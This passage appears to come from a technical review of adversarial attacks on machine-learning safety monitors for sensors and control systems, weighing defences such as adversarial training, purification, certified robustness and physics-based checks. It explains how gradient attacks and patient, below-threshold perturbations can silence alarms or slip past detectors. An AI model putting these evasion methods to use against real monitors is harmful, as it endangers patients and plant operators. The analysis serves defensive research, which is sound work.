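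The loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs is harder to avoid. The PGD-trained network in the table classified 82.46% of unaltered images correctly, while the ordinary network of Ilyas and colleagues, which had a different design, reached 95.3% on the same dataset. The weak pattern described earlier illustrates why adversarial training can lower accuracy. The pattern predicts the label 81% of the time unless an attacker reverses it, so a model trained against that attacker has to ignore it, even when there is no attack.

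For a safety monitor, this loss means more missed hazards or more false alarms in normal use. The rule-based loss function for insulin monitors caused a similar drop in the LSTM's F1 score. A developer can limit the drop by choosing ε to match what an attacker could plausibly change, rather than copying 8/255 from image research, which would make no sense for a glucose sensor.

### Retrained sensor models

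The tests on sensor data report large improvements, but nearly all of them used perturbations that the researchers had prepared for a different model.

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, used the same Case Western bearing recordings as Chen and Yan. Each classifier used twelve features of a 0.1-second window, such as its mean and peak, to label it as normal or as one of three kinds of damage. The attacker knew the features but not the classifier, so computed FGSM on a separate neural network. At ε = 0.05, the F1 score fell from 1 to 0.83 for a random forest and from 0.96 to 0.52 for quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training windows, stayed at 0.99.

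Retraining with 20% of the training data perturbed at ε = 0.03 improved the scores at every ε tested, from 0.01 to 0.05. The improvement appears only in a chart, so its exact size is uncertain.

The same paper's error counts partly show how often FGSM hides a damaged bearing, which Chen and Yan's success rates left open. At ε = 0.03 and before retraining, the random forest labelled 498 of 658 healthy windows as damaged, but only 3 of 3,693 damaged windows as healthy. Two other classifiers missed 4 and 1 damaged windows. The danger in this test was therefore almost entirely false alarms, though an attack aimed at the label "normal" might have hidden more damage. The attack also changed the computed features directly, which someone tampering with the vibration sensor could not do.

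Forecasting models have shown even larger gains. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) trained one LSTM to predict a household's power use and another to predict how many days a hard disk had left. They then retrained each on the original data plus five perturbed copies, each made with a different ε. The table gives the root-mean-square forecast error at the largest ε, which was 0.25 for power (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 11 for disks (on a scale from 0 to 255).

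| Model and attack | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Household power, FGSM | 0.375 | 0.093 |
| Household power, BIM | 0.458 | 0.107 |
| Hard disks, FGSM | 0.298 | 0.048 |
| Hard disks, BIM | 0.361 | 0.013 |

They report a reduction in error of up to 94.81% for the disks. Much of this is probably because the retrained disk model was a far better forecaster in general, not because it was more robust. Its error without any attack was 0.013, compared with 0.072 for the original, and one likely reason is that it trained on six times as many examples. The power model is a fairer test, because its error without an attack hardly changed (0.076 before training on BIM and 0.080 after).

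Their algorithm computes the perturbations on the original network, and they describe no new attack on the retrained one. The disk model's error under BIM was 0.013 at every ε from 3 to 11. An attack computed with the new weights would normally cause more error as ε grew.

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, state that they tested the retrained models on the original perturbed data. One task was to tell from brain-wave recordings whether a person's eyes were open. FGSM reduced an LSTM's accuracy on this task from 82.46% to 58.54%, and retraining restored it to 81.28%. Retraining helped much less against PGD, raising accuracy from 62.43% to only 65.13%, even though the perturbations had not been updated to target the retrained model. BIM was weaker than FGSM in this experiment, which suggests that the iterative attacks were badly configured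 and that accuracy under well-configured ones could be lower.

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) reduces computation by training on altered copies of each series instead of computing attacks. The most computationally demanding of the five versions adds 14.07% to the computation, and a combination of all five outperformed PGD training. This would be surprising if it held against stronger attacks, given how little random noise helped in 2014.

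Another defence is to use a different kind of model. In *RES-HD*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022) diagnosed bearing faults by turning each window into a vector of about 10,000 numbers and comparing it with a stored vector for each fault. They measured resilience by the ratio of a model's accuracy before an attack to its accuracy after it, and found their method up to 67.5% more resilient than deep networks. However, they generated all the perturbations with a convolutional network. The formula that produces the long vectors is smooth, so an attacker who knew it could compute gradients for this model too.

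The choice of network can affect robustness even without a defence. Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, attacked three networks that had learned to summarise time series without labels. On 128 datasets at ε = 0.1, the accuracy of one of them, TS2Vec, fell by at most 8%. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had found that FGSM reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2% on 85 datasets from the same archive. The difference is large enough to justify checking for masked gradients.

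### Smoothing, compression and purification

Engineers already use filters against noise, and can add one between the sensor and the classifier without retraining the classifier. How much a filter removes depends on the shape of the perturbation. Averaging each glucose reading with its two neighbours shrinks a perturbation that alternates between +4 and −4 mg/dL to about 1.3 mg/dL, but leaves a constant shift of 4 mg/dL unchanged. Taking the median of the three readings removes a single spike completely but, on a flat signal, leaves the alternating pattern at full size.

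Filters also add delay, because an average that includes the next reading has to wait for it. The wait is less than a tenth of a millisecond for a bearing sensor but five minutes for a glucose sensor. Averaging only the latest three readings avoids the wait but makes the result lag. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the average is 10 mg/dL too high. That error is larger than the perturbation the filter was supposed to remove, and overestimating glucose as it falls is dangerous.

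Compression discards detail from the input to try to remove the perturbation. Rounding is the simplest form. If a monitor rounds glucose to the nearest 10 mg/dL, adding 4 to a reading of 100 leaves the rounded value at 100, but adding 4 to a reading of 103 changes it from 100 to 110. About four readings in ten change like this, each by 10, so the average shift is still 4. Rounding therefore makes single readings harder for the attacker to predict, but it does not weaken an attack that adds up many small changes.

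A *denoising autoencoder* is a neural network that learns which detail to discard as it compresses an input into a few numbers and reconstructs a clean version from them. In *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2019) trained one on FGSM images of handwritten digits. They used only its first half, which reduces 784 pixels to 47 numbers, and a new classifier took those numbers as its input. Under FGSM, this classifier kept an average of 97.14% of its accuracy over ε from 0.01 to 0.50, compared with 15.95% without a defence and 38.14% with adversarial training.

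The attacker in that test computed FGSM on the old classifier and did not know about the autoencoder, which had been trained on this kind of perturbation. When the perturbations came from a different network, the share fell to 75.86%. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the defence could include it in the gradient, but they argue that software updates can change a defence faster than attackers learn about it. This may be true of a phone app, but a plant controller can run the same software for years.

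Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, are the most powerful filters in use. They learn to turn noise into realistic data one step at a time. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a defence that adds enough random noise to the suspect input to mask the perturbation, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. *NADD* (2026) notes that this *purification* does not change how the classifier is trained, whereas adversarial training adds a lot of training time and may still not generalise to new attacks.

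Adding too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, and adding too much destroys real detail. In a safety monitor, a model trained mostly on normal operation may also "clean" a rare but genuine sign of danger into something normal, a risk that image studies do not address.

Purification is also slow. *VideoPure* (2025) reports times of between 3.0 and 37.8 seconds for four diffusion methods on video, using one graphics card. The fastest method stopped far fewer attacks than the most effective one, which was not the slowest. Windows of sensor data are much smaller than video, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues mention a diffusion defence for classifying power-grid events that takes real-time limits into account. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter for insulin delivery but would rule the method out for braking.

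### Detectors and hidden gradients

A detector is designed to flag perturbed inputs rather than repair them. For time series, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe one approach that computes simple statistics of each series and looks for outliers, and another based on *local intrinsic dimensionality*, which measures how quickly the number of neighbouring examples grows with distance from the input in the network's internal representation. This number tends to grow unusually fast around perturbed inputs.

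Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, including a detector of this second kind. They computed the perturbations on the original classifier and ignored the detector. Making the classifier very confident in its wrong answers was enough to reduce accuracy on perturbed images to 5%. Nobody adapted the perturbations to the detectors trained on data from the SWaT water plant either, so the 99% that some of these detectors scored is weak evidence of protection.

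The nine defences all came from one leading conference and were claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The main finding was that seven had appeared to work because they depended on *obfuscated gradients*, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's own design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

For example, suppose a designer multiplies all the weights of the 300-input alarm by 50. The score of the unsafe window rises from 1.2 to 60. Every label stays the same, so the alarm is as easy to fool as before. But the probability of "unsafe" is so close to 1 that a computer working in single precision rounds it to 1. The loss gradient is then computed as zero, and FGSM leaves the window unchanged. An attacker who uses the gradient of the score instead of the loss gets the same signs as before, and the score falls by 75, to −15.

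*Defensive distillation*, an early and popular defence, had a similar weakness. It trains a second network to imitate the first network's probabilities, dividing all the scores by a large constant during training. The second network omits this division in use, so its scores become very large and its loss gradients tiny. Wong and colleagues list it among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated.

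Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of obfuscated gradients. Rounding and similar operations have no useful gradient. Random changes to the input give a different gradient each time. Defences that process the input through many repeated steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. In each case they found a substitute gradient that was good enough for an attack, for example by averaging over many random draws or by treating a filter as if it passed its input through unchanged. The substitute doesn't have to be accurate, because an iterative attack can correct for errors by taking more steps.

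The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training. The network trained on PGD kept 47% accuracy, and the paper found no sign that it hid its gradients. The paper adds that such training gives only limited protection against perturbations measured by anything other than the max norm. A small time shift in a sensor signal would be one example.

They also list symptoms of hidden gradients, several of which appear in the sensor and image studies above. One is a single-step attack that beats an iterative one, as in the brain-wave experiment. Another symptom is that perturbations from another network work better than the target's own, as they did slightly in 2014. Gradients may also be hidden if a larger ε does not do more damage, or if an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails. At ε = 0.50, an attacker can turn every image of a digit into the same grey, so the autoencoder's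 high average must be partly due to the weakness of the attack.

Passing these checks proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as sufficient, although some defences hide their gradients without showing the symptoms. Weak iterative attacks can also give misleading results. After the collapse that Pan observed, measured accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD broke the network.

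### Why the attack must adapt

Testing a defence with perturbations made for the undefended model measures how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. This is worth measuring, and may even be the most relevant test for a product whose details stay secret. But it gives little evidence of how the defence will perform once an attacker learns of it, and with commercial equipment an attacker may be able to do that just by buying a unit and examining it.

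A defender would have to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Experiments cannot do this, however many attacks they include. Only the proofs discussed in the next section can, and only for perturbations up to a stated size. An experiment can, however, give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and enough effort to exploit it. If the defence still holds, there is at least some reason to rely on it.

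*TARO* (2026) reports that random purification methods have proved substantially less robust in newer tests than had been claimed. The earlier attacks had not computed gradients through the purifier, or had not allowed for its randomness. Athalye and colleagues had described both mistakes in 2018.

### A comparison on driving systems

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these defences on the same tasks in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. In one task, OpenPilot's camera model estimated the distance to the car ahead. They perturbed the part of each video frame that showed that car and measured how much the estimate changed, in metres. A positive error makes the car look farther away than it is, and a negative one makes it look closer.

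| Defence | FGSM, car within 20 m | Auto-PGD, car within 20 m | Random noise, car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.34 | 34.45 | 0.14 |
| Median filter | 17.60 | 25.57 | −1.89 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 4.62 | 5.04 | −24.18 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 4.17 | 5.84 | −43.04 |
| Diffusion model | 6.60 | 4.98 | −5.27 |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At short range, where an overestimated distance could cause a collision, three of the defences removed most of the error. The median filter hardly helped against FGSM.

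The last column is closer to ordinary driving, since random noise had almost no effect on the undefended model. In that column, the randomised defence made a distant car look 24 m too close, which could cause needless braking. Chen, Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about adversarial training from the −43.04 m figure. That figure seems to be an exception, because the same model's average error at that distance was below 1.5 m under each of the three other attacks.

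Training a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. On a second task, detecting stop signs, FGSM lowered an undefended model's overall detection score to 72.65%, while a model retrained on sticker-like perturbations scored 40.78% under FGSM.

Filtering took around 20 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 0.3 m. The diffusion model took one to two seconds, 50 to 100 times as long, during which the car moves 14 to 28 m. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this delay unacceptable. They favour retraining partly because it adds no delay once the model is in use.

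They tested the retrained models on images they had already perturbed, and they describe no attack that takes any of the defences into account. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had cut the accuracy of a defence based on the same kind of random resizing and padding to 0%, so the good results of resizing and padding at short range probably would not survive an adaptive attack.

These findings all concern cameras. The delays and the need to test at several distances, or in several operating states, should carry over to other sensors, but the error figures do not. A filter also has far less redundant data to use in a window of six readings than in an image, where every pixel has many similar neighbours.

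The table below sets out the main defences. A dash means that the study gives no separate figure.

| Defence | Strongest attack tested | Cost without an attack | Added delay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, images (Wong and colleagues) | 50-step PGD on the defended network | 82.5% accuracy, against about 95% for an ordinary network | None |
| FGSM training with random start, images (Wong and colleagues) | 50-step PGD on the defended network | 83.8% accuracy, against about 95% | None |
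| Retraining on FGSM, bearings (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi) | FGSM from a substitute network | — | None |
| Retraining on BIM, household power (Krishan and colleagues) | BIM, apparently computed on the original network | Error of 0.080 instead of 0.076 | None |
| Retraining, brain waves (Galib and Bashyal) | PGD computed on the original network | — | None |
| Denoising autoencoder, images (Sahay and colleagues) | FGSM by an attacker unaware of the defence | — | One pass through a small network |
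| Median filter, driving (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | Auto-PGD, not adapted to the filter | Up to 1.9 m of distance error under mild noise | About 20 milliseconds |
| Diffusion model, driving (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | Auto-PGD, not adapted to the diffusion model | Up to 5.3 m of distance error under mild noise | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Detector based on local dimensionality, images (Athalye and colleagues) | High-confidence attack on the original classifier, not adapted to the detector (5% accuracy left) | — | — |

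## Defences that rest on proof or on system design

Designers can go beyond experiments with a *certificate*, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label of a given window. They can also accept that the classifier will sometimes be wrong and limit the effect of a wrong label on the plant.

### Pushing the epsilon box through a network

Under a max-norm limit, the permitted intervals for the inputs form a box. *Interval bounds* are computed from this box through the network, one layer at a time. A unit's smallest possible value comes from the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The opposite ends give its largest value. A ReLU replaces any negative end with zero, and the new intervals become the inputs of the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible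 score for any other, no perturbation in the box can change the label.

The 300-input alarm has only one layer, so an ε of 0.07 can move its score by at most 0.07 × 0.05 × 300 = 1.05. The unsafe window's score of 1.2 therefore stays between 0.15 and 2.25, and the alarm is certain to sound. At ε = 0.1 the score can range from −0.3 to 2.7, and FGSM produces the lowest score, −0.3. The alarm is certain to sound for this window at any ε below 0.08.

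In deeper networks the intervals are too wide because the method ignores how units' values vary together. Suppose two hidden units both copy a reading that lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The output is always 0.1, but interval bounds put it between −0.1 and 0.3, so the certificate fails. A failed certificate therefore does not prove that a successful attack exists.

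Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call such methods conservative in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Exact methods always determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, but by then they had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the values that the units compute). Layer-by-layer methods had not worked on networks large enough for ImageNet either. These limits should matter less for a monitor with 24 inputs. Intervals also suit sensor data because each input can have its own interval width. A developer can allow a change of 4 mg/dL for glucose, 0.15 units for insulin on board, and no change for a pump state that the attacker cannot alter.

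### A vote over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* works with any classifier, whatever its design. It makes many copies of the window, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small shift of the whole cloud of copies cannot change the winner. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label is safe against any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

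R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. With only two labels, the formula reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and "unsafe" wins with a probability of at least 0.95, R is 0.5 × 1.645, or about 0.82.

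The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network's answer. It also holds only at a chosen confidence level, since the system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on p₁ at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which limits R to 1.23 when σ = 0.5.

FGSM can change all n inputs by ε at once, producing a perturbation of Euclidean length ε√n. A defence proven to hold within a Euclidean radius R is therefore guaranteed to withstand such a perturbation only up to ε = R/√n, a limit that shrinks as the input window gets longer.

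| Window | Inputs | Guaranteed ε for R = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Short monitor window | 24 | 0.17 |
| The alarm with six channels and 50 steps | 300 | 0.047 |
| Bearing vibration | 2,048 | 0.018 |

To guarantee that the label stays the same when each of 300 inputs changes by up to ε = 0.1, the certified radius R would have to be 1.73. With noise of σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, that would take about 26,000 noisy copies, all classified the same way. With σ = 1, it would be enough for the winning label to have a probability of 0.96, but the noise would then be as large as the normal variation in the signal.

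The loss from the conversion depends on the classifier. The 300-input alarm loses nothing because its weights all have the same size. If the alarm relied on a single input, its true tolerance would be about 17 times the converted radius. No proof that uses only the votes can recover this loss, because Cohen and colleagues showed that for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same label probabilities would change its answer.

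The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly and was provably correct within a radius of 0.5 on 49% of all images. For a radius of 3.0, the best classifier labelled 44% of unaltered images correctly and was provably correct within that radius on 12% of all images. In max-norm terms, a radius of 0.5 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels guarantees protection only against changes of up to about a third of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit file.

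*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the original network usually has to be trained on noisy data, or the vote tends to be poor. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off between noise and accuracy for a gas-sensor classifier. Gaussian noise also makes little sense for an input that records only whether a pump is on or off. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the method to inputs with both continuous and discrete parts.

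Certificates often understate a classifier's robustness, but the shortfall is hard to measure. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. However, the measured figure covers only inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, while the certified figure covers all inputs. The attacks were also generated on a substitute model, and a stronger attack might have closed some of the gap.

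### Certificates made for time series

A Euclidean certificate treats a signal that arrives one step late as heavily perturbed, even if its meaning is the same. Certificates designed for time series use other distance measures, but the two discussed here both contain mathematical errors.

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, measure a perturbation by how much it changes statistics such as each channel's mean. Their method classifies copies of a window with zero-mean noise added and copies with shifted-mean noise added. If the most common label is the same for both sets, a formula converts the label shares into a bound δ on the shift. On WISDM, a set of accelerometer recordings of six activities, test accuracy was 83% at δ = 0, and about 28% of the windows had a certified δ of at least 1.

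Belkhouja and Doppa's proof covers only a constant shift of a whole channel, but they state that the label is safe against any altered series whose channel means stay within δ of the original. The broader claim is false, because an FGSM perturbation that raises half of a channel's readings and lowers the other half leaves the mean unchanged but can still silence an alarm. The formula for δ also uses the covariance of the noise where it should use the inverse, so δ grows as the noise shrinks, whereas in Cohen and colleagues' formula it shrinks. For a single channel with a noise variance of 0.1, this error makes δ ten times too large. The 28% is therefore not a reliable guarantee.

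*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) compares two time series by matching each reading in one with a reading at the same or a nearby time step in the other, so a slightly delayed copy counts as close to the original. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) used DTW to certify anomaly detectors in *Fortifying Time Series*. They took the median score of 1,000 noisy copies of each 50-step window, which gives a Euclidean radius. They then converted this into a DTW radius by allowing for how much the signal varies within four steps of each reading. A signal that varies too much gets a radius of zero.

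The table shows results for σ = 0.5. For the F1 score here, a whole anomaly counts as detected if the detector flags any part of it.

| Data and detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after | Windows with a certificate | Average published radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite telemetry (SMAP), COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.06% | 0.037 |
| Mars rover telemetry (MSL), COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.92% | 0.057 |
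| Water data, TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99.07% | 0.120 |
| UCR-1, DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.89% | 0.351 |
| Credit card data, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.86% | 0.232 |

Liu and colleagues report minimal loss of detection performance in general, but the losses on the rover and water data are large. More noise can increase the loss. On another dataset, raising σ from 1 to 2 increased the average radius from 0.121 to 0.456 but cut the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.315.

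The published radii also appear to be too large. Let r be the Euclidean radius, A the Euclidean length of the allowances for all the readings, and M the largest single allowance. The triangle inequality supports a DTW radius of r − A, but the paper uses √(M² + r² − A²) − M, which is usually larger. For a straight line that rises by 0.025 at each of 50 steps, with r = 0.82, the paper's formula gives 0.33 and the triangle inequality gives 0.11. A counterexample is the same line shifted four steps earlier, held at its last value at the end, and raised by 0.03 throughout. Its DTW distance from the original is at most 0.29, inside the published radius of 0.33, but its Euclidean distance is 0.89, beyond the 0.82 that the votes guarantee. Both formulas reach zero when r = A, so the share of windows with a certificate does not change.

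### What a certificate leaves out

The last row of the table shows that a certified label can still be wrong. Nearly every window of credit card data had a certificate, but the detector was almost useless. A monitor that always output "safe" would be perfectly robust, because changing the input would never change its output.

A certificate also gives no guarantee for changes larger than its bound. A proof that a classifier's output stays the same when glucose readings shift by up to 4 mg/dL offers no protection against an attacker who reports 250 when the true value is 70. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes smoothing guarantees as covering additive perturbations, a term that does not describe delays or missing readings well.

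At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. A glucose monitor classifies 288 windows a day, so it could issue a wrong certificate about every three and a half days.

When an alarm makes repeated decisions, an attacker who can wait will act in a window that has no certificate. For the 300-input alarm at ε = 0.1, these are the windows with scores between −1.5 and +1.5, close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. If a missed alarm then changes the dose, the next window comes from a state that the patient would not otherwise have reached, and a certificate for an earlier window does not apply to it.

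### Analysing the controller and the plant together

Closed-loop verification analyses the classifier together with a model of the plant. It calculates the *reachable set*, which contains every state that the plant could enter under any permitted attack, and checks that none of them is hazardous. If the loop includes a neural network, the calculation must bound the network's output for every state in the set at every step, so the error from loose bounds accumulates.

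The mathematics is clearer for linear plants without a neural network. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that predicts each sensor reading and uses the difference between the received and predicted readings to correct its estimate of the plant's state. A detector raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The attacker controls all the sensors and keeps the difference just below the threshold.

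Suppose the plant's state decays at a rate of 0.1 a minute, the sensor noise is at most 2 units, and the correction gain is 0.5. The estimate is never wrong by more than about 1.7 units without an attack. The alarm threshold on the difference between the sensor reading and the estimate must be about 3.7 to avoid all false alarms. An attacker who holds the difference at 3.7 can gradually push the error to 18 units without triggering an alarm. To keep the hidden error below 1.7, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.33, which is far below the sensor noise, and the alarm would sound almost constantly.

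Stafström and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general: to guarantee that a hidden attack does no more damage to the estimate than ordinary disturbances, a designer must usually accept false alarms. A lower gain also limits the attacker, but the estimate then responds more slowly to real readings. If the plant is unstable, a hidden attack can make the error grow without limit unless a local controller stabilises the plant first.

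Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, rewrite a controller so that it behaves identically when there are no disturbances or attacks but gives a hidden attacker a smaller reachable set. The method requires that any unstable behaviour in the plant be visible from the sensors the attacker does not control, and it assumes a secure link from the controller to the actuator.

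### Redundant sensors and fallback controllers

Independent sensors provide data that the attacker may be unable to change. If two uncompromised glucose sensors read 68 and 72 mg/dL, the median of three sensors stays between 68 and 72, whatever the third one reads. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong. Redundancy fails if one compromised computer can rewrite all the readings. Adding more classifiers to the same sensor is a poor substitute, since attacks transfer between networks.

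The *Simplex architecture* pairs a complex controller, here a neural network, with a simple one that engineers have verified, so they don't have to prove anything about the network. The network runs the plant only while the simple controller could still bring it back to safety, and switching logic hands over control before recovery becomes impossible.

The switching logic still depends on sensor readings, but a safety margin can protect against small perturbations. Suppose a fallback insulin program is safe to start whenever glucose is at least 80 mg/dL, and an attacker can shift readings by at most 4. If the logic switches before the reading falls below 84, true glucose is still at least 80 at the handover. A real system needs a further margin for the drop between readings. This protects against every perturbation within the limit, including those produced by FGSM. However, the fallback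 will sometimes start when the main controller was doing no harm, and staying on a low insulin rate for too long is also dangerous. The margin does not protect against larger changes, such as a false reading of 250.

### Recovering the readings after detection

Switching to a fallback controller means giving up the better one. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to keep the better controller running by reconstructing the corrupted readings. They place a diffusion model between the traffic sensors and the controller of a set of traffic lights. When a detector flags a problem, the model estimates the true traffic from the suspect readings and recent history, and the controller uses that estimate.

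In simulations based on traffic from three cities, Li and colleagues' recovery method gave an average travel time under attack 6.77% lower than RobustLight, an earlier recovery method. The average was 12.75% lower when a quarter or half of the sensor data was missing. The attackers could query the controller but had no access to its gradients, and they did not target the recovery model. Li and colleagues applied the recovery directly to attacked readings, so the results do not account for detection errors.

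MDRC compares less favourably with fixed-time signals, which use no sensors. With half the sensor data missing, fixed-time signals gave shorter travel times than MDRC in 6 of the 15 combinations of traffic data and controller. In the worst case, average travel time was 912 seconds with MDRC, 756 with RobustLight and 369 with fixed-time signals. Under the small perturbations, MDRC usually did better than fixed-time signals. A simple fallback may therefore be better when much of the data is missing, while recovering the data may be better when the readings are only slightly wrong.

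Li and colleagues also ran the system for 9.16 hours with real roadside radars and a commercial signal controller, but this run did not include an attack. They added two separate measurements to estimate a processing time of 38 milliseconds for each one-second cycle. The controller kept enforcing its own limits on signal phases and timing, which restricts the effect of a wrong recommendation regardless of how well the recovery works.

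### Do safeguards beat a more robust model?

A physical model can test whether a prediction is possible. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to maintenance software in which a neural network estimates an engine's remaining life and a language model decides whether to order work. Remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. The monitor carries an engine's recent accepted predictions forward at that rate and sends the case to a human if the new prediction differs too much from the result.

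This gives a bound on what a hidden attack can achieve in one step:

largest hidden shift = slack + threshold

The slack is the distance between the unattacked prediction and the limit set by the engine's history. Suppose the history implies 80 remaining cycles, the unattacked prediction is 83, and the monitor's threshold is 18 cycles. An attacker can then lower the prediction by at most 3 + 18 = 21 cycles, to 62, without triggering the monitor. This bound does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation.

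Arunkumar and colleagues compared the physics check with other defences on NASA's simulated jet engine data. The table gives the share of windows from healthy engines in which an attack could cause a false order for immediate maintenance. The fixed attack adds the same precomputed perturbation to every window.

| Defence | Normal windows sent to a human | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
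| None | 0% | 70.2% | — |
| Adversarial training | — | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Statistical outlier detector | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The physics check was about ten times as effective against a single adaptive attack as a more robust model was. This is the best evidence here that adding a safeguard around the model can help more than hardening the model itself.

The advantage may not hold when the attack continues. Each accepted prediction becomes part of the engine's history, so a patient attacker can lower the estimate a little at a time. An idealised attacker of this kind caused false orders in 63.8% of healthy windows. Using only the history confirmed at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%, but with inspections every 50 cycles the rate was 65.5%. Arunkumar and colleagues did not run the same persistent attack against adversarial training,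 so it is unclear which defence would do better against it.

Hiding a failing engine is the more dangerous attack. The physics check blocked every one-step attempt, but a persistent hidden attack succeeded in 22.1% of cases with or without the check. That attack was limited by how far the perturbation could raise the network's prediction.

A safeguard that relies on the corrupted reading can make an attack more likely to succeed. Another part of ConfGuard rejects any maintenance order that disagrees with a fixed rule applied to the network's estimate. Used alone, it raised the success rate of the sensor attack from 54% to 88%, because it rejected the inspections that the language model had sometimes chosen as a precaution. With the physics check added, the rate fell to 12%.

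Safeguards outperform a more robust model mainly when they use something the attacker cannot change, such as an independent sensor or a physical law tied to a trusted record. The evidence for classifiers is weaker. Arunkumar and colleagues say their check does not transfer to classification, because any probability between 0 and 1 is physically possible. A safety monitor would need to apply a similar check to a physical quantity, such as predicted glucose. A developer can combine such a check with a more robust model.

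False alarms are the most obvious drawback. Sending 2.7% of normal cases to a human may be acceptable in engine maintenance, but the same rate in an insulin monitor that checks every five minutes would mean about eight false alarms a day. An attacker can also cause alarms deliberately. A perturbation designed to trigger the ConfGuard monitor sent 96.1% of cases to a human. If the response were an automatic shutdown instead, the attacker could stop the plant almost at will.

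The threshold has to be loose enough to tolerate errors in the model of the plant or the predictor, which leaves room for small attacks. In simulated fleets, a one-step hidden attack could cause false orders in 5.5% of healthy windows when the predictor's errors were smooth and moderate. The share rose to 28.5% with larger, more erratic errors, and to 65.9% when the predictor's output reflected wear only after a delay and then dropped abruptly.
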